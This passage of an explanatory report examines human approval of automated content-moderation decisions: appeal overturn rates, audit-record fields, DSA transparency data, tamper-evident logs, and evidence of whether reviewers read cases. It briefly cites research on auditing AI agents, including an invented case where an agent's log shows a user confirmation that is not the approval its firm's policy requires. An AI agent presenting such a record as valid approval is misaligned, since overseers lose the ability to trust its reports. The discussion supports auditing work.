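Neither figure is an error rate for removals, because both also cover posts that platforms left up and accounts they suspended. The centre's earlier report, for April 2025 to March 2026, separates these groups. (The numbers of default decisions by group are approximate, and the one for suspended accounts comes from subtraction.)

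| Type of dispute | Decisions after review | Share overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Suspended accounts | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The centre makes a default decision in the user's favour when the platform doesn't send the content. Nobody has judged the post in these cases, so the decisions aren't evidence that the platform was wrong. Counting them as reversals would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%.

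The removals are the most relevant to an approval gate, and the centre disagreed with the platforms on about half of them. Rates for single rules are uncertain because they rest on few cases. For example, the centre overturned 22 of 36 removals (61%) under rules on dangerous organisations, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 75%. Where the centre reversed decisions to leave content up, a reviewer may have wrongly rejected a proposed removal in some cases, but many of the posts were probably never proposed for removal. The centre notes that most of the Slovak hate speech in one group's disputes had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or never received an assessment.

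Content left up also accounts for most of the reversals behind the 74% figure. The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content* reports nearly 5,000 reviewed decisions. A Turkish news report, *ACE, ilk şikayette kaldırılmayan içeriklerin yüzde 74'ünü itirazla kaldırttı*, counts 1,872 of these as hate speech that platforms had left up and 1,098 as scams. Of the hate speech cases, 82% broke the rules, as did 940 of the scams. The two groups make up about three fifths of the reviewed cases and two thirds of the reversals. The centre overturned roughly 60% of the remaining decisions.

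The Turkish report mistakenly treats the 74% as posts that came down. Some of the reversals favoured people whose posts had been removed, and platforms don't have to follow the centre's decisions. The centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three campaign groups and knew of only a handful that they had carried out.

The rise from 59% to 74% doesn't prove that platforms got worse. The two periods share six months, and the mix of cases changed. The centre began accepting disputes about scams in December 2025, and by the end of March it had reviewed only 45 cases in which a platform had left a scam up. Campaign groups also submit posts in bulk and presumably choose clear violations. In one batch about racist abuse after a football match, the centre overturned all 20 decisions it had reviewed.

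Platforms also influence which cases the centre can judge. It can often view a post that is still online through a link, but it depends on the company to supply one that has been taken down. It reviewed about two thirds of the left-up cases it decided and only a third of the removals. The Journal gives YouTube the highest overturn rate, at 93%, although YouTube's owner, Google, supplied only two of the more than 850 items requested. Nearly all of the YouTube cases must therefore have involved videos or comments that were still up.

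Even an overturn rate for removals alone would not give the overall error rate, because wronged authors are more likely than others to dispute a decision, as with complaints to Meta. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wronged authors and 0.5% of the others file a dispute, the appeals body receives 500 valid complaints and 475 invalid ones. If it decides them all correctly, it overturns 51% of the disputed removals, although only 5% of all removals were wrong.

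If the platform's error rate doubled to 10%, the overturn rate would rise to 69%. It would also rise to 68% if the error rate stayed the same and half of the people with bad complaints stopped filing them. Reviewers can't tell from the overturn rate alone which of these happened.

Individual reversals on appeal are more useful to the people who run a gate. They can trace each one to the reviewer who approved the removal and to the case file she saw, which may have lacked the caption or the right translation. Once the platform has confirmed that the appeals body was right, they can also add the post to the library of planted test cases.

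## What to write into the record

To trace a mistaken removal to the case file the reviewer saw, a platform must have kept a record of both the file and the decision. The table shows such a record for the bus post, with invented details.

| Field | Entry for the bus post | Kind of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Full text of version 1, with its hash; no picture; not a reply | Observed |
| Proposal | Remove for a slur, score 0.87 | Observed |
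| Model | Slur classifier, version 14 | Observed |
| Policy | Hate speech rule, version 6 | Observed |
| Routing rule | Score between 0.80 and 0.98: send to the English hate speech queue | Observed |
| Hold state | Left up | Default |
| Expiry rule | Drop the proposal after 24 hours | Default |
| Times | Queued 9:00, opened 11:00, decided 11:02 | Observed |
| Displayed | Full text, the rule, links to its exceptions and to a note on the word | Observed |
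| Opened | The exceptions, not the note | Observed |
| Reviewer | No. 4471, English hate speech team, may approve, reject or escalate | Observed |
| Decision | Reject the removal | Asserted |
| Reason | Quotes the slur to condemn it; see the sentence about speaking up | Asserted |
| Escalation | None | Default |
| Action | None; post still up at 11:02 | Observed |

The record needs the text itself because the author may later edit or delete the post, and a link would then no longer show what the reviewer saw. Just before removing a post, the software can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed.

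Recording the model and policy versions helps the platform find related cases. If engineers learn that version 14 of the classifier misreads quotation marks, they can look up every removal it proposed. The routing rule needs its own entry because the score alone wouldn't explain why a person saw the case, since thresholds may change as the queue grows or shrinks.

The three times distinguish how long a case waited from how long the reviewer spent reading it. The record also lists what the screen displayed separately from what the reviewer opened, because a reviewer may see a link to the exceptions and never click on it.

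The reviewer's role often matters more than her name. On cross-check's list route, for example, a regional team's agreement meant less than an approval by the Early Response Team, which could authorise a removal. If a reviewer escalates a case, the record should also include who received it, when and why, and should keep her view separate from the final decision.

The recorded reason should cite a specific passage. "Permitted use" could apply to thousands of posts, while citing the sentence about speaking up gives a second reviewer something to check. The decision and the action should have separate entries because a removal command can fail, leaving a post online after a reviewer has approved its removal.

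### Observed, asserted and default entries

An observed entry comes from an event the software registered, such as a click or a score. The software can register that the classifier produced a score of 0.87, but not that the post breaks a rule. An asserted entry is something the reviewer stated, such as her decision and reason. A default entry is a value the software filled in from a setting, without anyone choosing it for this case.

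"Slur" in the reason field might be the classifier's label, the reviewer's own conclusion, or text that the form copied from the proposal, so the database should store where each value came from. Zhao (2026) makes a similar point about software agents in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Anyone checking a claim must know who wrote each record, because trust in the record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

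Mixing the three kinds can make an expired case look like a human decision in the record. Suppose the network removes posts when their cases expire, and nobody opens the bus post within 24 hours. When the case joined the queue, the software assigned it to reviewer 4471 and copied the classifier's reason into the form. When the time runs out, the software calls the same function as the "approve" button.

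| Field | If the software mixes the entries | If it keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Approved | Expired, removal carried out |
| Reviewer | No. 4471 | Assigned to no. 4471, no decision submitted |
| Opened | No such field | Never |
| Decided | 9:00 the next day | Never; expired at 9:00 the next day |
| Reason | Slur | Classifier's reason: slur. Reviewer's reason: none |
| Automated decision | No | Yes |

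A developer who reused existing code could produce the middle column by accident, and the network would then wrongly tell the author that a person had made the decision.

The statistics would be wrong as well. Suppose reviewers approve 500 of 1,000 proposed removals, reject 200 and never reach the other 300, which go through on expiry. If the software records those 300 as approvals, the network will count 800 human approvals instead of 500. It will also calculate an overturn rate of 20%, although reviewers rejected about 29% of the cases they decided.

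The database can block an entry of "approved" or "rejected" unless the reviewer submitted that decision from her own session. The field for the deciding reviewer should stay empty until she submits it. If a reviewer opened the case but ran out of time, the record should show that she opened it and that the time expired, with no decision.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to explain their restrictions to the people affected, in "a clear and specific statement of reasons". As Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, summarises the article, the statement must give:

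- the restriction and, where relevant, the countries it covers and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether the company used automated means
- the law or contract term it relied on, and why the content falls under it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The duty applies to restrictions, so a platform that rejects a proposed removal and leaves the post up doesn't owe the post's author a statement. But the EU's list of restrictions includes demoting content and disabling access to it, so a platform that hides a post or reduces its reach while holding it for review probably owes the author a statement before any reviewer has seen the case.

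Under Article 24(5), online platforms must also send their statements to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that platforms must remove personal data first, and that the database leaves out the content and the options for redress. The bus post's text would therefore not appear there even if the network had removed it. Entries can be searched for six months and downloaded for 18, after which the Commission archives them.

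The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists two fields for automation on the form. One records whether detection was automated, as a yes or no. The other records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The page does not define these labels, so the table shows the most natural readings.

| What happened | Automated detection | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds and removes a post by itself | Yes | Fully automated |
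| A reviewer approves a classifier's proposal | Yes | Partially or not automated |
| A proposal expires and the removal goes ahead | Yes | Fully automated |
| A user reports a post and a reviewer removes it | No | Not automated |
| Software removes a copy of an image that a person banked | Yes | Fully automated, though a platform might choose "partially" |

An approval gate fits two of the labels. A platform could call its removals partially automated because software proposed them, or not automated because a person made the final decision. Neither label would show whether the person decided before the removal took effect or whether they read the post.

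In September 2026 the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements over the previous 180 days, with 43% of decisions marked as fully automated. The total covers 367 platforms. Legally, online platforms include marketplaces and app stores as well as social networks. These figures are only as reliable as the labels the platforms chose.

### How platforms fill in the database

Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms in November 2026. The form has a required field for why the content falls under the rule. In 18 of the statements, no free text anywhere gave such a reason, and under a stricter reading, 24 gave none. Most of the 18 restated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. The only statement that satisfied both readings was about a browser extension the platform had removed for requesting two named permissions it didn't use.

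Two of the statements contained what were effectively default entries. One platform put "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts of the case. Another admitted it didn't know the date of the content and had copied the date of the decision so it could upload the statement. Software that checks only whether a field is empty would accept both.

The sample is small, and almost all of it is from one day. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent coder. The statements users received may have contained more detail than the public versions.

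The form itself may cause some of the vagueness. The most common category in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with platforms' rules and suggests that platforms may choose this one so often partly because the categories are poorly designed, since the categories and the rules seem to cover partly different subjects. The paper's evidence from a classifier is tentative because the classifier agreed only modestly with a single human annotator.

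The largest recent study, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), examines automation and consistency. It compares all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the platforms' own transparency reports, which from that period had to follow a common EU template.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | The platform's own report |
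|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | None marked fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 99% partially automated, after detection without automation | Very high share solely automated |
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | Similar share for actions on its own initiative |
| X | Nearly all marked not automated | 20.9 million actions on its own initiative, none of them in the database |

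Meta's database entries are the most striking ones for approval gates. Meta's report for the first half of 2025 attributed 81% of removals of ordinary Facebook content to automation. If Meta counts a decision as partially automated whenever people trained the model or wrote the rule, the report and the database could both be accurate by their own definitions. But a reader of the database might conclude that a person took part in every removal on Facebook.

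X's entries are hard to believe for other reasons. It marked almost all of its roughly 220,000 statements as concerning synthetic media and only a few dozen as text. It also reported making nearly all of these decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

Some platforms left most of their decisions out of the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content under its terms, but the database has about 170,000. For advertisements, the two sources give nearly the same number of actions, 48 to 49 million, but very different figures for how many involved automation. Missing entries therefore can't explain all of the discrepancy in the automation figures.

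Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is more accurate. The differences could come from mistakes, separate teams that count differently, or different readings of the same label. The researchers recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks of the transparency reports before publication. These checks would catch a wrong country code but not a false "not automated" label.

The database has had these problems since it began. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes earlier research in which platforms met the formal requirements but left out many optional details. The post's language is one of the optional fields, even though a platform's error rate can vary widely by language. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes the same contradiction between Meta's reports and its entries, and a similar one at X. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023),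 a study of the first 100 days, also found the most inconsistencies at X.

### Logging overrides and their reasons

The ICO advises organisations to log when and why reviewers override an AI system's decisions. It also expects organisations to log review decisions more generally, with the considerations behind each final decision, and to have a way to re-review or overturn those decisions, for instance if there is "one rogue human reviewer".

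The wider log is more useful for an approval gate. The careful reviewer in the earlier example rejected 59 of 1,000 proposals and approved 941, including ten mistaken ones. A log of overrides would contain her 59 rejections but none of the ten wrongful removals, and it would have no entries for a reviewer who approved everything.

If the platform asks reviewers for reasons only when they override the software, approval becomes the easier choice. Asking them to mark a passage in both cases avoids this. When approving a removal, a reviewer would mark the words that break the rule, and a colleague could later check whether she had overlooked the sentence after them.

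### The costs of a detailed record

A platform that keeps a full copy of every disputed post will store some of its worst material, along with innocent posts that users may have deleted. Each extra copy of an intimate image adds to the risk of a leak. The platform can store this material separately, limit who may open it and log each access. Once the time for appeals and audits has passed, it can delete the content and keep the rest of the record.

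A hash kept after deletion can confirm that a copy found elsewhere matches the deleted post, but nobody can read the post from the hash. Short posts get less privacy, because someone who suspects what a post said can hash their guess and compare.

The record also monitors the reviewer, since the times and clicks that help an auditor reconstruct a decision could help a manager enforce a quota. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 practitioners about keeping records for algorithmic accountability and found that some employees resisted it. According to Brandes's summary, most respondents who saw record-keeping change their organisation called the change positive. Others described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records or falsified them. In one account, somebody changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

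The survey did not focus on content moderators, but they would have similar motives. A reviewer who knows that very short reading times count against her can leave a case open while she does something else. The platform can reduce the pressure by storing a number in place of her name, not giving her line manager the list that matches numbers to names, and deleting records of individual clicks after a few months. It would have to keep those records long enough to investigate appeals, so some monitoring is unavoidable.

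Reviewers can also give reasons out of habit. If they choose from a list, some will pick whichever option is rarely questioned. Free text has the same weakness, as the statements in Brandes's sample suggest, although those were public notices and not reviewers' notes. "Quotes the slur to condemn it" looks reasonable in a single record, so the platform has to look for repetition across many. If one reviewer gives this reason for 95 of 100 rejections while colleagues with randomly assigned cases from the same queue give it for 50, her reasons probably don't reflect what she read. The platform can also shuffle the list. If the first option stays popular whatever it is, reviewers are choosing by position.

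### What append-only and signed logs protect

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or delete old ones. To correct a mistake, the platform adds another entry, and both remain visible. This would stop a manager from changing "expired" to "approved" a year later, unless they can get around the software.

A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Somebody with enough access could recalculate every later hash to make the chain look intact. If an outside auditor holds a copy of a recent hash, known as a checkpoint, the recalculated chain won't match it. A digital signature adds evidence of which system or user account wrote an entry, because only the holder of a secret key can produce that signature.

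All of these methods protect entries only after someone has written them, so they can't reveal a removal that nobody logged. To find those, Zhao recommends comparing the log with an independent record in which every relevant action has to appear. At a content gate, this could be the log of the service that takes posts down. If reviewers approved 94 removals and that service carried out 97, at least three took place without approval. The comparison has to match individual cases as well as totals, because an approved removal that was never carried out could offset one that nobody approved.

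Zhao also gives an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its software agent sends outside the company. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. Signing the agent's log would preserve the confirmation, but the confirmation still wouldn't be the approval that the firm's policy requires.

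A log can preserve a false entry as easily as a true one. Brandes took an invented record of a disputed decision and rewrote the dissenting votes as agreement. The false version passed every automatic check, and only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker did not write would have exposed it. Brandes also wrote a truthful record of a wrong decision, in which a reader could find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence. A record of the bus post could work the same way. If the reviewer had approved the removal and marked only the slur as her reason, anyone who read the stored text to the end would find the sentence she had missed.

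## What a recorded approval shows about the reviewer's reading

Suppose that reviewer 4471 had approved the removal of the bus post. The record would include her permissions, her two minutes on the case and the word she marked. If the post's author complained, the network might cite this record as proof that a person had examined the post. Whether it is proof depends on what the network is claiming.

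### Five claims behind one entry

People may take the single entry "approved" to support any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| An authorised account clicked "approve" | The login, the account's permissions, and whether the click covered one case or a batch |
| The screen displayed the evidence | The version of the post sent to it, and confirmation that pictures and video loaded |
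| The reviewer read the evidence | Enough time, signs that she moved through the material, or a reason she could only have taken from the post |
| She understood it | Knowledge of the language and the rule, and correct answers on similar cases |
| The decision was right | A judgement by somebody who had not seen hers |

A recorded approval does not prove that the named reviewer made a separate decision about that case. Colleagues may share a login, or a script may click through cases in a reviewer's session. If the software lets a reviewer select 50 cases and approve them together, one click creates 50 entries that look the same as 50 separate decisions.

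The second, third and fourth claims build on each other, because a reviewer can't read a post that never loaded or understand one she hasn't read. The fifth doesn't depend on them, since someone who approves everything unread will usually be right and a careful reader will sometimes be wrong. The outcome of an appeal therefore doesn't show whether the first reviewer read the post.

### What a run of approvals implies

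An approval gives a little information about whether the reviewer read the case, and we can calculate how much with Bayes' rule. Suppose 95% of proposed removals are right. One kind of reviewer reads every case and approves 98% of the right proposals and 20% of the wrong ones. Another kind approves everything without reading it. The platform doesn't know which kind it has hired, so it starts by assigning each a probability of 50%.

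The reader approves 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.941 of all proposals, while the non-reader approves all of them. After n approvals in a row, the probability that the reviewer reads is

0.941ⁿ / (0.941ⁿ + 1).

| What the platform sees | Probability that she reads |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One approval | 48% |
| Ten approvals in a row | 35% |
| Fifty approvals in a row | 5% |
| Approval of one planted error | 17% |
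| One rejection | 100% |

One approval is very slight evidence that a reviewer isn't reading the cases, since a reviewer who doesn't read always approves and one who does occasionally rejects. Fifty approvals in a row are much stronger evidence, because a reviewer who was reading would have rejected about three of them. The platform learns more from how a reviewer handles a single planted error than from ten ordinary approvals.

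The results depend on the assumptions. If the platform had good reason to start with a 90% probability that the reviewer reads the proposals, fifty approvals would lower it to 30%. If 99.5% of proposals were right, fifty approvals would leave the probability at 23% instead of 5%, because even a careful reader would find little to reject. A reader who rejects fewer right proposals is also harder to tell from a non-reader. About a third of the reader's rejections in this example are mistakes, and if she never rejected a right proposal, the probability that she reads would be 11% after fifty approvals.

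A rejection proves that the reviewer reads the cases only because the non-reader in the example never rejects anything. If the non-reader instead rejects 6% of cases at random, he approves almost as many as the reader does, and ordinary decisions are almost no evidence of whether a reviewer reads. Planted errors still distinguish the two, because the reader rejects 80% of them and the non-reader rejects 6%. If the probability that a reviewer reads starts at 50%, one rejected planted error raises it to 93%.

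The most important assumption is that a reviewer reads either every case or none. Under this assumption, the platform can treat the other 49 approvals as evidence about whether she read the fiftieth. If she instead tossed a coin before each case to decide whether to read it, there would be a 48% chance that she had read any given approved case, however long the run of approvals. A rejection would show that she had read that post, but it would not be evidence about whether she read the next one.

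Reviewers probably read some posts but not others. Someone might read posts with middling scores and approve the system's decision on high-scoring ones without reading them, as the ICO found hiring managers doing with applicants. The platform should do the calculation separately for each range of scores, and perhaps for each language and each part of the shift. It should also count fifty copies of the same spam message as one case, because a reviewer who read the first and approved its removal would approve the rest.

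### Time on the case

The time a reviewer spends on a post can show that she did not read it. At 400 words a minute, which is faster than most people read, a 200-word post takes 30 seconds. A reviewer who approves its removal after three seconds has not read it, unless she had already seen a copy. Any minimum reading time should depend on the material, though, because a person can recognise a familiar picture in under a second, and the first line of an advertisement for fake passports may be enough to justify removing it.

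A long time proves much less, because the software measures only how long the case was open. Suppose 90% of the cases that reviewers read stay open for more than 30 seconds, and so do 30% of the cases they don't read. If an approved case starts with a 48% probability of having been read, a time above 30 seconds raises that probability to 74%. If reviewers who don't read the cases learn that the platform questions short times, and 80% of unread cases come to stay open that long, the same time raises the probability only to 51%.

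A low enough average review time can show that most cases went unread, although averages are usually hard to interpret. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how software at the American health insurer Cigna compared patients' diagnoses with lists of the tests and treatments the company covered for them, and doctors signed off the denials. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds.

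A doctor approved each of the 300,000 denials, in an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours in total. If reading a patient's file properly takes a minute, the doctors could have read at most one file in fifty, even if they spent no time on the rest. The average doesn't show whether they read a few files or none, but it does show that they didn't read most of them.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple tool for matching codes on routine, low-cost claims, helped doctors get paid faster, and did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill. If the task was only to compare two codes, a doctor may have had little to read. But then the doctor's approval added little to the software's check, and Cigna could not also present that approval as a medical judgement.

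In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. One issue is whether health plans that assigned medical necessity decisions to a medical director allowed Cigna to rely on software in this way. The ruling doesn't establish how the doctors worked, because at that stage the court considered whether the patients' allegations would support a claim if true.

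### Scrolling, playback and written reasons

Scrolling and playback logs are also better evidence that a reviewer skipped material than that she read or watched it. If she played only the first 20 seconds of a video and the passage at issue is 14 minutes in, she didn't see it. But even if the log shows that the passage played, she may have been looking at another window or had the sound off. A short post like the one about the bus requires no scrolling, so a scrolling log can't show whether she read it.

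The platform also has to know what a sensible reviewer would do. If she has only a minute for a long video, skipping to the marked passage may be the best use of it, even though this looks lazy in a log. She also has to watch enough on either side to see whether somebody is reporting a threat or making one. A rule that reviewers must play every video to the end would make the logs look thorough, but it would also lengthen the queue, and some reviewers would let the videos play without watching them.

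A written reason can be stronger evidence that the reviewer read the post if it names a detail that the software's summary left out. Suppose the summary for the bus post is "User repeats a slur about a family member". If the reviewer writes that the author wanted another passenger to speak up, she must have got that from the post. "Contains a slur" could come from either the post or the summary.

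The test works only if the summary leaves something out, which is difficult with a post of two sentences. It also fails if a reviewer can ask a language model to write her reasons, since the model can pick out details from a post she has never opened. A detail from the first line shows only that she read that line, so details from near the end are more useful.

A note that lacks details from the post is weak evidence that the reviewer didn't read it, because a conscientious reviewer in a hurry may read every word and write only "slur". A note with a good detail doesn't show that her decision was right. For example, she could mention that the post's author wished somebody had spoken up, but forget the exception for quoted slurs and approve the removal.

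### Whether anyone had opened the file

American courts have repeatedly examined records meant to show whether a person looked at a file. When a company discovers apparent child sexual abuse material, federal law requires it to report the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports on to the police. Police normally need a warrant to open private files, but they may repeat a search that a private company has already made, as long as they don't go beyond it. Whether police need a warrant can therefore depend on whether an employee opened the file or software only matched its hash to that of a known image.

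In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered four email attachments that Google's software had matched in 2015. Nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened them. Google's report labeled each one "A1", an industry code for a sex act involving a prepubescent child. A police agent opened all four without a warrant, then applied for a warrant to search the account. His application described the attachments in detail but left out how Google had identified them.

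The government argued that the agent had merely confirmed what Google's staff already knew. The court disagreed, because the code gave only the child's general age and the general kind of act, and the agent learned exactly what the images showed by opening them. Google kept the hashes of known images but apparently not the images themselves, and nothing in the evidence identified the employee who had viewed the originals, so nobody could ask that person what they had seen. The court vacated the conviction. By then, the agent's task force had started getting a warrant whenever the company had not viewed the images.

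The report form has a field for whether the company viewed the "entire contents" of a file. In *United States v. Maher* (2d Cir. 2024), Google had answered "No" and explained that nobody had reviewed this file for the report, but that a person had once reviewed a file with the same hash and found apparent child pornography. NCMEC labelled the file "Unconfirmed" when it passed it on. A police investigator then opened the file without a warrant and told a judge that Google had reported an image of child pornography, but did not mention that the report rested on a computer match alone.

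The court held that she had needed a warrant, but it upheld the conviction because the police had reasonably believed they didn't need one. Designers of approval records can learn from her affidavit that an accurate field helps only if the people who summarise the record include it.

For *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed people who send, process and investigate these reports. They found that platforms sometimes failed to indicate on the form that a person had viewed a file. An empty field may therefore mean that nobody looked or only that nobody ticked the box, and police may have to get a warrant for a file that an employee had examined. The form's wording also makes a "no" ambiguous, because an employee who watched half of a long video has not viewed its entire contents.

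The report in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026) was more informative. Google's software had matched 156 files, and the report identified the 31 that a reviewer had opened and found to contain apparent abuse material. A detective later opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant, and the court could say that this was unlawful because the report showed which files the reviewer had opened. (It upheld the conviction because the evidence used against the defendant came to light months later and through several other events.) If the report had recorded only that Google had reviewed the upload, a reader would probably have assumed that someone had opened all 156 files.

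The 31 correct matches out of 31 are some evidence about the other 125, but even if Google had picked the 31 at random, the result would be compatible with about a dozen mistaken matches among the rest. The Fourth Circuit also pointed out that the evidence didn't show how accurate Google's reviewers or its matching software were. Even for the 31, the record showed that a person had looked at them but not how often such a person is right.

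Other appeals courts think a match is enough. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed police to open matched files without a warrant, reasoning that matching is so accurate that an officer learns nothing new. The Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026 in *United States v. Brillhart*. In its view, Google had used a computer so that one person did not have to confirm what another had already concluded. The court rejected the comparison of a hash with a label on a box, because software computes the hash from the data that make up the image. It cited an estimate that two different sets of data have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a hash.

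That leaves three appeals courts on each side. The Eleventh Circuit has the better argument on the narrow point of whether a person has seen this picture, when the files are identical. If an employee looked at an image last year and the same image turns up today, opening it again adds nothing to what a person knows about it.

Some matched files are not identical. Google has told courts that its hashes can identify "exact or very similar" images. Its video tool flags a file if any part matches, including slightly altered copies and known clips mixed with innocent footage. Inexact matching was the problem in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), where the software sent 19 reports on about 220 files and noted that no employee had viewed them. A magistrate judge had told the police that they needed no warrant because someone at Google had viewed the originals. The appeals court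 knew of no ruling that extended this argument to inexact matches, and it declined to do so itself. It upheld the conviction because the police had relied on the magistrate in good faith.

Two organisations can also confirm a file without anybody looking at it. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) describes a 16-second video that Snapchat's software had matched. NCMEC then confirmed it only by matching it to visually similar files that its staff had viewed earlier. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the police's decision to open the video. The defendant asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, and its docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) lists the request for the justices' conference of 28 September.

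These rulings concern privacy, so they don't settle what counts as human review of a removal. But they address the same factual question that arises when a platform removes a copy of a banked image and claims that a person approved the removal. An exact match supports the claim that someone approved removing the picture. It can't show that the reviewer was right, and matching repeats any mistake on every copy, as happened with the Colombian police cartoon. The match also covers only the picture, so a reviewer who approved removing one post has not read the caption on the next. The caption hardly matters for known abuse images, but it can matter for a war photograph.

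### When the law treats an approved decision as automated

European courts have considered how much a person must contribute to a decision before their involvement counts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this rule to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that staff on a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

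The appeal court found the human involvement in Uber's decisions little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had. Uber claimed that people had made the decisions but did not show what those people contributed, so the judges did not need to prove that nobody had read the drivers' files. A platform that closes a seller's account could face the same problem if its only evidence is a name and the word "approved". Training records, the case file and a reason specific to the account would put it in a much stronger position.

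In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the customer who receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman whose loan application the bank then refused. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave her only general information and argued that it just produced scores and its customers made the decisions. If producing the score didn't count as a decision, each company could say the other was responsible, and the woman would have no protection against either.

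The ruling applies imperfectly to content review because it involved two companies, while a platform usually runs both the classifier and the review team. Like the British rules, it would matter mainly when a platform closes an account that provides someone's income. Even if the platform then convinced a court that its reviewer had opened the file, it might still have to answer the argument that the score had in effect decided the outcome.

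Varying the score while keeping everything else the same would test that argument better than measuring the approval rate, since a high rate alone would not prove it. Suppose a platform takes 200 mistaken proposals to close accounts and shows them to half of its reviewers with a score of 0.60 and to the other half with a score of 0.95. If the first group rejects 160 of them and the second only 80, the displayed score has changed the outcome in 80 of the 200 cases, even if every reviewer spent two minutes on each file and scrolled to the end.
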